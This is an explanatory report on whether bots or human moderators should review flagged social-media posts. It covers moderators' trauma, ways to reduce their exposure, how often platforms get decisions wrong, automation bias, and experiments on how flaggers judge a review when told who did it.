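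Applying these percentages directly to flags would be a mistake. A parole board decides whether somebody goes free, while a person who posted a flagged insult usually loses one comment. People who reject AI in parole decisions may not object to a bot deleting spam. Closing an account that somebody depends on for income is more like the hiring case, so the public's dislike of unsupervised decisions is more likely to apply there.

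The party differences found in 2021 may no longer hold either. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Republicans who disliked fact-checking software in 2021 may also have objected more to the fact-checking than to the software, and nobody seems to have asked them since about bots that review flags.

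People disagreed far less about whether they should be told when AI is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% were against it. The flaggers who asked Zhang and colleagues where in the process humans are involved wanted much the same thing, and a platform could tell them no matter how it divides the work.

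## Would bots spare human moderators from disturbing material?

Five of the flaggers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of bots relieving some of the strain on human moderators. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media at Penn State University, also supports this, citing "an ethical need for automated content moderation" in the university's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*. He argues that moderators do something useful for society and need protection from seeing harmful content day after day.

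The argument for bots is that reviewing disturbing posts harms moderators, and bots can settle many of those posts before anyone sees them, so fewer people are harmed. There is good evidence that many moderators are unwell, and bots can clearly handle some of the posts. Whether fewer people are harmed is less certain, because it depends on what the platform does with the working time it saves.

### How much harm the work does

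Researchers have only recently begun to measure moderators' health, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few scientific attempts. One of the more thorough, *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 166 moderators recruited through a technology company's contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see graphic material every day.

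In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored high enough on questionnaires for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories and avoiding their triggers, and between 42% and 49% did for probable depression. Questionnaires can only suggest a diagnosis, but trained evaluators also interviewed the American participants. They found that the moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, and that the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

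The two groups had only 45 people in total, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger. The moderators were also twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. That count can include episodes from before they took the job, so the work may not explain the whole gap.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, found that 24.4% of the moderators they surveyed had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in earlier research that relied on an anonymous online survey. The earlier figure may be too high for moderators in general, because people whose work upsets them may be keener to answer a survey about it. Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. Their lower figure is still above the 17.2% that another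 study found among students, even though 44% of the company's moderators saw distressing content less than once a month or never.

Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the weekly and monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. If exposure causes the distress, a bot that reduced a moderator's exposure from daily to weekly could help a great deal. Spence and DeMarco put everyone with daily exposure in one group, so they can't show whether seeing five disturbing posts a day instead of twenty would help.

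Poor mental health may also partly explain the higher reported exposure. The moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and a person who is already unwell may find more content distressing. The earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found the same link between frequency and distress, but it too measured both only once.

The job has other problems besides disturbing posts. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure alone does not determine the risk. Symptoms were worse among moderators who had more stress outside work or who coped by avoidance, and those who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, mention moderators who felt that constant accuracy checks put them under as much pressure as a quota. Those checks would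 remain even if a bot removed the worst videos.

Better treatment may not be enough either. Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023), in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, interviewed the in-house team of a mid-sized platform that supported its moderators well by the industry's standards. The moderators still found the work "extremely taxing".

### Lawsuits and settlements

Moderators have also taken their employers to court. Two sued Microsoft, saying the work had given them PTSD (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018, *But Who Protects the Moderators?*). In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed PTSD on the job (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026, *No Evidence of Protection*). A Spanish court later ruled that a Facebook moderator's mental trauma came from the work.

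The Spanish ruling is the strongest evidence of these, though it concerns one person. The settlements are weaker evidence because a company may settle to avoid a trial, whatever it believes about the cause. They are also small compared with the cost of moderation. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, companies reportedly pay a single contractor as much as $500 million a year, about ten times the Facebook settlement.

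### What a bot can settle before anyone looks

The simplest way to spare moderators is to recognise files that somebody has already judged. The platform computes a short code, called a hash, from a banned video and keeps it on a list. When a user uploads a file with a matching code, software removes it. Some versions also catch copies that a user has cropped or compressed. Once one person has watched the video, nobody has to watch the copies that match. Matching doesn't catch new footage, such as a beating filmed that morning.

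For new material, the platform needs a bot that can judge a post it has never seen, and how much such bots decide without a human varies widely. X removed more than two million posts for hate speech in the period covered by its 2024 transparency report, but only 0.25% of those removals (roughly 5,000) happened without a human moderator, according to *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). TikTok's bots make most of its EU removals alone, but those removals cover every kind of violation, while X's figure covers only hate speech, which often depends on who is talking about whom. Neither company reports what share of the disturbing posts a bot handled alone. Large language models, which have taken over much of the human review at Meta, have probably raised that share since 2024.

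Recognising a disturbing topic is much easier than deciding what to do about it. Wen, Crowe and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics*, tested whether five models could distinguish messages about matters such as suicide and abuse from ordinary ones. The best, GPT-4o, was 99.5% accurate. The test was easy, because the sensitive messages came from counselling sites and the ordinary ones were cheerful small talk. Even perfect accuracy would not be enough to decide what to do with a flagged message, because a plea for help and a message urging someone else to die are both about suicide, and a platform should treat them very differently.

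Reddit's volunteer moderators have for years used AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules they write. Wen and colleagues summarise interviews with 16 of them, in which some said the bot took over menial work and protected them from some of the emotional labour, though they had to check for its mistakes. Spence and DeMarco call the benefit of AI filtering for paid moderators limited, because the moderators still have to review what the software flags. Their objection is fair if the bot only finds posts for people to read, but weaker if it closes cases itself.

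A bot's mistakes can also spare moderators from disturbing material while exposing users to it. If a bot wrongly decides that a video of a killing breaks no rule, no moderator has to watch the video, but it stays up and users may come across it.

### Forty disturbing posts instead of a hundred

In an invented example, users flag 1,000 posts, 100 of which are disturbing. A bot reviews 800 of the posts, including 60 of the disturbing ones. Human moderators review the other 200, 40 of which are disturbing. They see 60% fewer disturbing posts than they would without the bot, but those posts make up 20% of their queue instead of 10%.

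Disturbing posts make up a larger proportion of the human moderators' queue whenever the bot resolves a smaller share of them than of other posts. That seems likely if most flags concern spam or harmless arguments and many disturbing posts need context to judge, as footage of an air strike does. On a platform where most disturbing posts are copies of known files, that proportion could fall instead.

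What this means for each moderator depends on staffing. Suppose five moderators each reviewed 200 posts a day before the bot arrived.

| What the platform does | Posts people review | Disturbing posts among them | Moderators | Disturbing posts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no bot | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 5 | 20 |
| Bot settles 800, everyone stays | 200 | 40 (20%) | 5 | 8 |
| Bot settles 800, three moderators go | 200 | 40 (20%) | 2 | 20 |
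| Bot settles 800, four moderators go | 200 | 40 (20%) | 1 | 40 |
| Bot settles only the 60 disturbing posts | 940 | 40 (4%) | 5 | 8 |

If the platform keeps all its moderators, each one's exposure falls by more than half. If it keeps only as many as it needs at the old pace, one moderator remains and sees twice as many disturbing posts as before. Review will probably be slower because the bot has taken the easy cases, so the platform might need two moderators. Each would then see 20 disturbing posts a day, as before, and the bot would reduce exposure only for the three who lost their jobs.

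The remaining 40 may also be worse to review than the 60 that the bot settled, because moderators have to look more closely when a case isn't obvious. A *Washington Post* podcast that Das and colleagues quote describes moderators pausing a video, rewinding it and zooming in to see what is happening.

It's unclear whether it is better for one person to see 40 disturbing posts in a day or for five people to see eight each. Giving them all to one person exposes fewer people, but splitting them means nobody sees 40. Anyone who saw either number each day would count as having daily exposure in Spence and DeMarco's survey, so its results don't favour either arrangement.

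As the bottom row of the table shows, 740 of the 800 posts that the bot settled were not disturbing, so concern about trauma is no reason to take those away from people. The platform may want a bot to handle them because it is faster or cheaper, and moderators may be glad to lose the tedious ones. But the dull posts may also give moderators a rest between disturbing ones. A platform that cared only about exposure would use its bot on the 60 disturbing posts and leave the other 740 to people. In either case, people who check samples of the bot's decisions would still see some of the 60.

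### Blurring the posts that people still have to see

The moderators in the example still have 40 disturbing posts to review, and platforms have tried to make such posts easier to look at. In 2019 Facebook gave moderators settings that blurred images or muted sound. Sometimes moderators could decide from the text alone.

Das and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test whether blurring works. Each person classified nine images: three sexual, three violent and three harmless. Some saw the images unblurred, while others saw a medium or strong blur that they could not change, or a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, by clicking on parts of the image or by moving the mouse over those parts.

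Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points with the fixed medium blur and by 27 with the strong one. People who could reveal parts of the image with the mouse were as accurate as those who saw no blur, and about as fast. Of those who used the mouse, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40% of those who saw no blur and 51% of those who had to click to reveal what was blurred.

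So the design of the tool matters as much as the blur. But the participants were imagining the job after doing it for only about 15 minutes, and their reactions to six violent or sexual images are weak evidence of how they would react to a year of them. Das and colleagues also found no significant difference in the balance of positive and negative feelings during the task.

The results with real moderators are less encouraging. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring in Google's review queues. Greyscale improved moderators' mood, and they still caught the most violent images. Blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over it. This may be because moderators have to uncover hundreds of images a day, while the volunteers who liked blurring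 each reviewed only nine.

More recent work also casts doubt on greyscale. McDonough and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Meta's option to blur or grey out content did not reduce harm in a simulated moderation task. They themselves tested a tip that circulates among journalists who handle violent footage, asking about half of 202 participants to imagine a thick pane of bulletproof glass between themselves and each image. Imagining the glass made no difference to their mood or anxiety, or to how often the images came back to them afterwards.

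Such tools may be more useful for video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that turning footage into a cartoon, or showing pleasant videos between clips, significantly reduced negative emotions. But according to McDonough and colleagues, looking at pleasant pictures of things like baby animals during breaks increased experienced moderators' stress in *Awe Versus Aww* (2022).

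None of this helps with text, and hate speech was the material Spence and DeMarco's moderators encountered most often, with 77% reporting it. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides which group is under attack and rewrites insults in milder language. They tested it with 80 people who moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group of participants. In interviews, participants described the tool as a buffer, but they were no less tired or upset than people who read the original comments.

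They also judged the softened comments to be less severe. This caused no problem when they only had to say whether a comment was hateful, but it could if a platform used their ratings to decide how harshly to punish the commenter.

### Sending the worst posts to specialists

A platform can also send its worst posts to a small group of specially trained moderators. A bot is well suited to picking out these posts because it only has to recognise their subject, which Wen and colleagues found language models could do. In the example, one specialist could take all 40 disturbing posts, and the other moderators would see none.

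That specialist would see disturbing posts every day, the pattern that Spence and DeMarco linked with the most distress. They instead recommend rotating moderators between types of content and building in breaks. A specialist might cope better than the average moderator, though. Of the 46 people in their survey who saw distressing content daily, 16 had healthy or low scores for distress. But nobody knows how to pick such people in advance, and those who coped badly may already have left the job.

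Little evidence supports the training. McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month resilience programme in which moderators' burnout did not change and their resilience fell slightly. Moderators who used the wellbeing service at Spence and DeMarco's company had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering), but their general distress was not significantly lower.

### The people who label the examples

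A bot that can recognise a disturbing image has usually learned from images that people labelled. Das and colleagues write, "We do not get automated algorithms without some up front exposure". Even mild material can have an effect. They mention a project in which some people had nightmares after labelling news articles for a fairly harmless purpose. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) calls labellers' exposure "an underappreciated problem" and links it to the shortage of disturbing images for training.

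Labelling is not harmful in itself. The data labellers in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group were in much better health than the moderators, presumably because of what each group had to look at.

Total exposure can still fall. Suppose people label 6,000 disturbing posts to train the bot in the example. The bot spares moderators 60 disturbing posts for every 1,000 flags, so it offsets the labelling after 100,000 flags, which a large platform would soon receive. The platform would need more labelling whenever its rules changed or a new kind of abuse appeared. The labellers may also work for another firm and have worse support than the moderators, which this calculation leaves out.

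Large language models may need fewer labels. In their main test, Wen and colleagues gave the models written instructions instead of training them on examples. But companies also employ people for red-teaming, which means provoking AI systems into producing harmful output so that the companies can fix the weaknesses. Gauthier and colleagues warn that similar risks to mental health are emerging in this work.

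### Moderators who lose their jobs

A moderator who loses her job to a bot may not feel that it has helped her, even though she no longer has to watch killings. She still has intrusive memories, but has lost her pay and possibly her access to the company's counsellors. Money worries could worsen her symptoms, since moderators under more stress had more severe symptoms in Gauthier and colleagues' study, both at the time and three months later.

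The next job may not be a relief either. Of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had come to moderation from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved with the move. Spence and DeMarco had not expected this and suggest that the company's support for moderators might explain it. The survey covers one unusual employer, but it shows that people can prefer moderating to the alternatives open to them.

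Automation most clearly benefits people who would otherwise have become moderators. It helps current moderators most if the platform keeps them on and gives each of them fewer disturbing posts, as in the second row of the table. Meta and TikTok have cut moderators as they automate, which looks more like the later rows.

### How much users care

The five flaggers who wanted bots to ease the strain on human moderators did not say what they would give up for it. The Penn State experiment that prompted Sundar's remarks measured how much people trust a bot, not how much they worry about moderators.

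A survey could measure that by asking users to weigh it against extra mistakes. Suppose the bot in the example gets six of its 60 disturbing posts wrong, where a moderator would have got three wrong. The survey could ask whether sparing somebody from seeing all 60 is worth three more mistakes. A person who had flagged one of those three posts might well answer differently from everyone else.

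## Would human moderators catch the mistakes that bots make?

P18 and P22, the two flaggers who wanted people to look for what the "AI" missed, assumed that somebody would notice when the bot might have made a mistake. They also assumed that the moderator who then looked at the post would judge it better than the bot did, and would have the time to look and the authority to reverse the decision. A drawback of checking is that moderators have to watch at least some of a disturbing video to review a decision about it.

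### The mistakes users complain about

Many complaints are about context. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of harmless comments that a model marked as toxic. In one, a Wikipedia editor with a terrible cold swears while thanking somebody for a good laugh. In another, a Pakistani gamer on Reddit complains about getting banned for typing a word that the gamer had used for 14 years but that many people consider a slur against Pakistanis. A moderator who read the first comment would see at once that it was friendly. The gamer's original message is harder to judge, because a moderator who didn't know who typed it might have made the same mistake as the game.

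The model that Lai and colleagues tested had learned from Wikipedia comments, where swearing is a better sign of abuse than it is on Reddit. Even among its most confident predictions, roughly two in five of the Reddit comments it flagged were harmless. When they tried a version on a live Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms. People who write in a dialect face a similar problem when a bot has learned mainly from writing that isn't in that dialect.

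Large language models handle slang and joking much better than that model did. Meta says its newer systems can adapt to regional code words and niche subcultures, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. But according to Harrison Dupré, Meta's employees say the systems often fail to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up.

A mistaken account ban can harm a user far more than a mistaken removal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) includes several cases from the *New York Times*. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March 2026 that Meta was about to delete her accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts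 over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Nothing she tried worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases aren't evidence against its newest models.

Users often can't tell what went wrong. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes Meta banning accounts, many of them queer or progressive, without a clear explanation. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about Meta's bans. Without a reason, a banned user doesn't know whether a bot misread a post, a person applied a rule strictly or a group of trolls sent in false flags, which makes it hard to write a useful appeal.

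Moderators can't catch some mistakes just by reading posts. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting and sharing. The next day it said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in bursts. To catch that mistake, a moderator would have had to check the account's activity records, not just its posts, within minutes.

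A bot can also mislead the person who checks its work. Wallace describes a complaint by the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about his opponent. A moderator who relied on that translation would have misread the comment.

### How often platforms get it wrong

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one in eleven or twelve was wrong. Social Media Today reported that Meta had put the figures at more than 90% and more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Removals seem to have become slightly more accurate, at least on Instagram, while Meta was giving more of the work to language models. But the figures combine decisions by bots and people, so they can't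 show which improved.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates these percentages. People label each post in a sample of removed posts as a violation or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The estimate therefore relies on people to catch mistakes. It leaves out missed violations because the sample contains only posts that Meta acted on.

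TikTok's figures are higher. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the EU in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today reports that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct.

However, platforms reverse many moderation decisions on appeal. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the reports that large platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the second half of 2025, platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 30% of 165 million appealed decisions were reversed over a longer period.

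People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so these percentages don't show that platforms get a third of all decisions wrong. A platform with a low reversal rate may make few mistakes, or it may be unwilling to admit them. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and TikTok in 46.2%. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered clearly unfounded, which may deter others from complaining.

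TikTok's two numbers are hard to reconcile. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times in six months. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the following six months. If 2.4% of those removals were wrong, that would be only 2.5 million mistakes. The difference may be because complaints can also concern accounts, or posts that TikTok made less visible. In any case, 97.6% is not a safe estimate of how often all of TikTok's moderation decisions are right.

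Outside reviewers side with users even more often. According to Maynard, independent bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and platforms lost 85.5% of them. But users submitted only about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves, so the cases were probably unusually strong or the users unusually determined.

People who flag posts can use this route too. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the centre reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech in the year to March 2026. It overturned 70% of them overall and 83% of TikTok's. The woman whose former partner wrote "Nice street. See you soon" might win such a case, but she would have to know that she could bring one.

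None of these reversal rates separates bots' decisions from people's. They show that a second review often changes the result, but not that humans are catching bots' mistakes.

### Checking 10,000 flagged posts

To compare ways of checking a bot's decisions, suppose users flag 10,000 posts, 2,000 of which break the rules. The bot removes 90% of those 2,000 and, by mistake, 5% of the other 8,000. In total, it removes 2,200 posts, 400 of them wrongly, and misses 200 violations. It judges 94% of the posts correctly, but 18% of its removals are wrongful because harmless posts outnumber violations four to one.

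Assume for now that human moderators never make mistakes. Assume also that the bot is unsure about 1,000 posts, which include half of its mistakes of each kind, and that appeals will come from a quarter of the people whose posts it wrongly removed and a tenth of those whose posts it rightly removed.

| What people check | Posts they view | Violations among them | Wrongful removals reversed | Missed violations found |
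|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Every removal | 2,200 | 1,800 | 400 | 0 |
| Everything the bot left up | 7,800 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Posts the bot is unsure about | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| A random 5% of all decisions | 500 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Appeals against removals | 280 | 180 | 100 | 0 |

Users' two arguments conflict most when moderators check every post the bot removes. They then view 1,800 real violations to restore 400 harmless posts. Without a bot they would have seen 2,000 violations, so the bot spares them only the 200 it failed to remove.

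Moderators who instead look for missed violations, by checking everything the bot left up, see only 200 among 7,800 posts. This kind of review is closest to what P18 and P22 asked for, and it hardly conflicts with protecting moderators. But the work is tedious. A moderator would read about 39 posts for each violation found, and could easily skim past one that consists of two friendly sentences from a former partner.

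Human moderators who check only the posts the bot is uncertain about can fix half of its mistakes with a tenth of the work. They miss the mistakes the bot makes with high confidence, which is a serious gap if those mistakes affect a whole dialect.

Samples correct very few posts directly, but they show the platform that 18% of its removals are wrongful, so that it can change the threshold or repair the bot. This matters because software repeats a mistake much faster than a person can. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A moderator handling one appeal might restore the post without realising that thousands of others had the same problem, which a large enough sample would show.

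Reviewing only appeals exposes moderators to fewer violations than reviewing every removal, but it helps only people who complain. In the example, 100 of the 280 appeals (36%) succeed, which is about double the share of all removals that were wrong. A platform's reversal rate on appeals can therefore be much higher than its overall rate of wrongful removals.

The conflict arises only with violations that are upsetting to see. If 1,500 of the 1,800 correct removals are spam, checking those is dull but harmless, and moderators see only 300 disturbing posts.

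### When the moderator is wrong too

Suppose moderators misjudge one post in ten. If they check all 2,200 removals, they restore 360 of the 400 harmless posts but also put back 180 real violations, so total mistakes fall from 600 to 420. If they misjudge one post in five, they restore only 320 harmless posts and put back 360 violations, so total mistakes rise from 600 to 640.

When a moderator decides each case again, the moderator's decision replaces the bot's, so checking reduces mistakes only if the moderator is wrong less often than the bot about those posts. In the example, the moderator has to be wrong less than 18% of the time. If the bot were as accurate as Meta's removals are now, the limit would be 8% or 9%.

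A Meta spokesman told the *New York Times* that the company's models make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. If that is right, having an ordinary reviewer redo every decision would make moderation slightly worse on average. But people and models may get different posts wrong, so a reviewer who reversed only the plainly wrong decisions could still catch many of the models' mistakes.

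Meta also says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. If the company counted mistakes this way in the test behind the 13% figure, the models beat Meta's average reviewers, but its best reviewers' decisions were still the standard. There are presumably too few of those reviewers to check everything.

Human moderators may miss some of the bots' mistakes because, according to heise online, Meta's models learned from its reviewers, including from their past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers consistently misread some kind of joke, the models may well make the same mistake, and a reviewer who checks the models' decisions will see nothing wrong.

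The comparison also varies with the type of violation. Meta says that in early tests its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another case, the AI detected a hijacked account from a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these looked harmless to a human reviewer. A person who checked that decision quickly might have reversed it and let the hijacker back in.

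### Ten comments and three sets of judges

People often disagree about which posts break the rules, although the example so far has assumed that they agree. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system, professional moderators and ordinary users judged the same ten comments from AOL's news pages. OpenWeb, which supplies the comment software, provided the data. The ten comments included two for each of five problems: violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing somebody's private information).

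OpenWeb had records of its AI's initial action on each comment and a paid moderator's final decision. The company then asked 863 registered users whether to leave each comment up or remove it, and received 8,588 answers.

The AI had published seven of the ten comments, and the moderators approved five. Users chose to leave comments up 66% of the time. On average, a user agreed with the AI on about 65% of the comments and with the moderators on about 55%. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 agreed more often with the moderators, and 222 agreed equally often with both.

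OpenWeb's AI was closer to users than the professionals were mainly because both the AI and the users were lenient. Users wanted to leave comments up 66% of the time, so even a bot that published everything would have matched their answers slightly more often than the AI did. Barnoy also reports a measure that allows for agreement by chance, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.19 with users, and the professionals scored 0.09.

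The moderators overruled the AI on four comments, blocking three that it had published and approving one that it had held back. Between 58% and 78% of users sided with the AI on each of the three blocked comments. Human oversight had therefore caught three missed violations by the company's standards, but produced three wrongful removals by the users' standards. Users were evenly split on the comment that the moderators approved, which was one of the two examples of hate speech.

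Users weren't always the most lenient, as 55% wanted to remove a sexually explicit comment that both the AI and the professionals published. It was the only one of the ten comments that a majority of users wanted to remove. The AI and the professionals both rejected two comments. Users were almost evenly split on one of these, a violent comment, and 56% wanted to keep the other, a personal attack.

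These numbers overstate how much users and professionals disagreed about the comments. In 38% of their decisions to publish, users said the comment wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they said it was toxic but not enough to remove, and in 8% they appealed to free speech. OpenWeb had also asked users what it should do with the comment, not whether the comment broke its rules. Moderators have to answer the second question even when the comment doesn't bother them personally.

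The AI's decisions weren't final either, because it sent each comment it published to a professional to check. A company can accept a lenient bot if a person will look at everything it lets through, so the study can't show how the AI would have decided without that check. The study also leaves out any comment that a bot filtered before a person could see it.

Four reversals out of ten tell us little about how often moderators overrule a bot in ordinary work, because ten comments are very few and the researchers and OpenWeb picked them as typical examples of each problem. Users saw only the text, without the article, the thread or the commenter's name. They were unpaid volunteers from one company's user base, and the company ran the survey and covered modest research expenses. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* notes in its summary that agreeing with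 users doesn't make the AI more accurate.

### Deciding beforehand what to trust a bot with

People can also oversee a bot without checking each of its decisions. Lai and colleagues tested "conditional delegation", in which people first identify where a model is reliable and let it act only there.

A participant searched a collection of comments for a word and looked at how the model had classified the results. If the model seemed to do well, the participant added the word to a list. The bot would then act only on comments that contained a listed word and that the model classified as toxic. Even "you" worked on Wikipedia. The word alone doesn't make a comment toxic, but the model was good at distinguishing insults from ordinary remarks in comments that contained it, so listing it caught many personal attacks.

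In the experiment, 240 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about moderation, each had to choose at least ten words. Adding their lists to the model still made it more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit, so a smaller share of what it flagged was harmless. The combination also beat a simple list of banned words on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker.

This arrangement eases the conflict between the two arguments, because moderators look at some examples of each kind of post instead of every removal. A platform could let a bot act alone on spam, for instance, after finding that it rarely gets spam wrong. But the experiment measured only how many reported comments were toxic, not whether people could find the violations that a bot misses. The lists would also need regular revision, since people invent new insults and turn old ones into jokes.

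### Agreeing with the machine

A moderator who can see the bot's decision may simply go along with it. Researchers call this automation bias, and P22 described something like it when he guessed that moderators only "confirm" what the software has decided.

Some participants in the experiment saw a list of the 15 words that the model relied on most, and they chose many of the same words. This did no harm on Wikipedia, because the model was good there. On Reddit, their lists were less precise than those of people who worked without the model. More than half of the participants who could see the model's output chose a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments. That word wasn't among the ten most popular choices of people who worked without the model.

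Lai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on a model when it was given unfamiliar kinds of data, where it was less accurate. If moderators behave the same way, they will trust a bot more on new slang or a language it handles badly, even though they should be more cautious in those cases.

This is indirect evidence about professional moderators, because the participants had little experience and were choosing keywords rather than reviewing flags. But they earned a bonus for choosing well, which gave them a reason to check the model's suggestions. A moderator with a quota may have a reason to skip that check, especially if approving a decision takes one click and reversing it requires an explanation. Still, OpenWeb's moderators overruled their AI on four comments, so moderators don't always defer to AI.

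The conflict in the example gets worse if moderators defer to the bot. Suppose they check all 2,200 removals but accept the bot's decision on half of the wrongful ones. They restore 200 harmless posts instead of 400, and they still see all 1,800 violations. A platform could avoid some of this deference by hiding the bot's decision until the moderator has made one, though reviews would probably take longer.

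### Enough time and authority

The number of bot removals is less of an obstacle to human checking than platforms sometimes suggest. TikTok's bots made about 98 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, and the company had 3,738 moderators there. If the moderators shared the removals equally, each would have about 210 to check per working day, which would take a little under two hours at thirty seconds each.

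These moderators already have other work, and some videos take longer than thirty seconds to judge. The greater objection may be that, if 97.6% of the removals were correct, each moderator would have to view about 205 real violations among the 210 posts every day to find five mistakes. At Meta, the "skeleton teams" that employees describe would presumably have less time for this than teams had before the cuts.

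It is harder to tell from outside whether human moderators have the final say. According to Constantin, an automated system rejected Hanson's appeal at about the time Meta promised to leave the final decision in such cases to people. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition that asks for human review of appeals, among other things.

Hanson had waited a week for her refusal, but Meta can provide quick human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election, after a court had threatened it with daily fines, Meta said a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, as one of its steps to treat the candidates equally.

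## Do users judge a review differently when told who did it?

Meta promised human review to Brazil's presidential campaigns. People who flag a post rarely get that promise, but a platform could easily tell them whether a human or a bot will review it. If they care a lot about having a human reviewer, learning that a bot will review the post should make the process seem less fair to them.

In most experiments on this question, participants hardly judged a review differently when told who did it. Shim and Jhaver's May 2024 experiment is the closest to real flagging, because participants had to flag something before they gave an opinion.

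### One flag and three thank-you messages

Shim and Jhaver showed American adults seven posts that broke common platform rules. One recommended drinking bleach to prevent Covid-19, and another offered software that generates credit card numbers. Each person chose a post and flagged it through a simulated form. The form's 54 versions differed in their menu of violations, how much of the rules they displayed, whether they had a text box, and their closing thank-you message.

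A third of the participants learned from this message that a team of human moderators would review the post, and another third learned that an automated moderator would. The rest read only "Thank you for reporting." Everyone then rated three aspects of procedural fairness, which is how fair a process seems regardless of whether people like its outcome. The aspects were whether the review would be the same no matter who flagged the post (consistency), whether flaggers could see enough of how the review works (transparency), and whether they could fully express their objections (voice).

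The table shows the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, given by the 2,936 people whose answers Shim and Jhaver kept. The standard deviations in brackets measure how much individual answers varied.

| Rating | Told of human moderators (972 people) | Told of a bot (976 people) | Told of nobody in particular (988 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.52 (1.45) | 5.55 (1.45) | 5.56 (1.46) |
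| Transparency | 5.27 (1.41) | 5.33 (1.34) | 5.32 (1.38) |
| Voice | 5.26 (1.55) | 5.32 (1.55) | 5.33 (1.54) |

The human and bot groups differ by at most 0.06 points, with the bot ahead each time. None of the differences is statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove that the type of reviewer has no effect, because an experiment can be too small to detect one.

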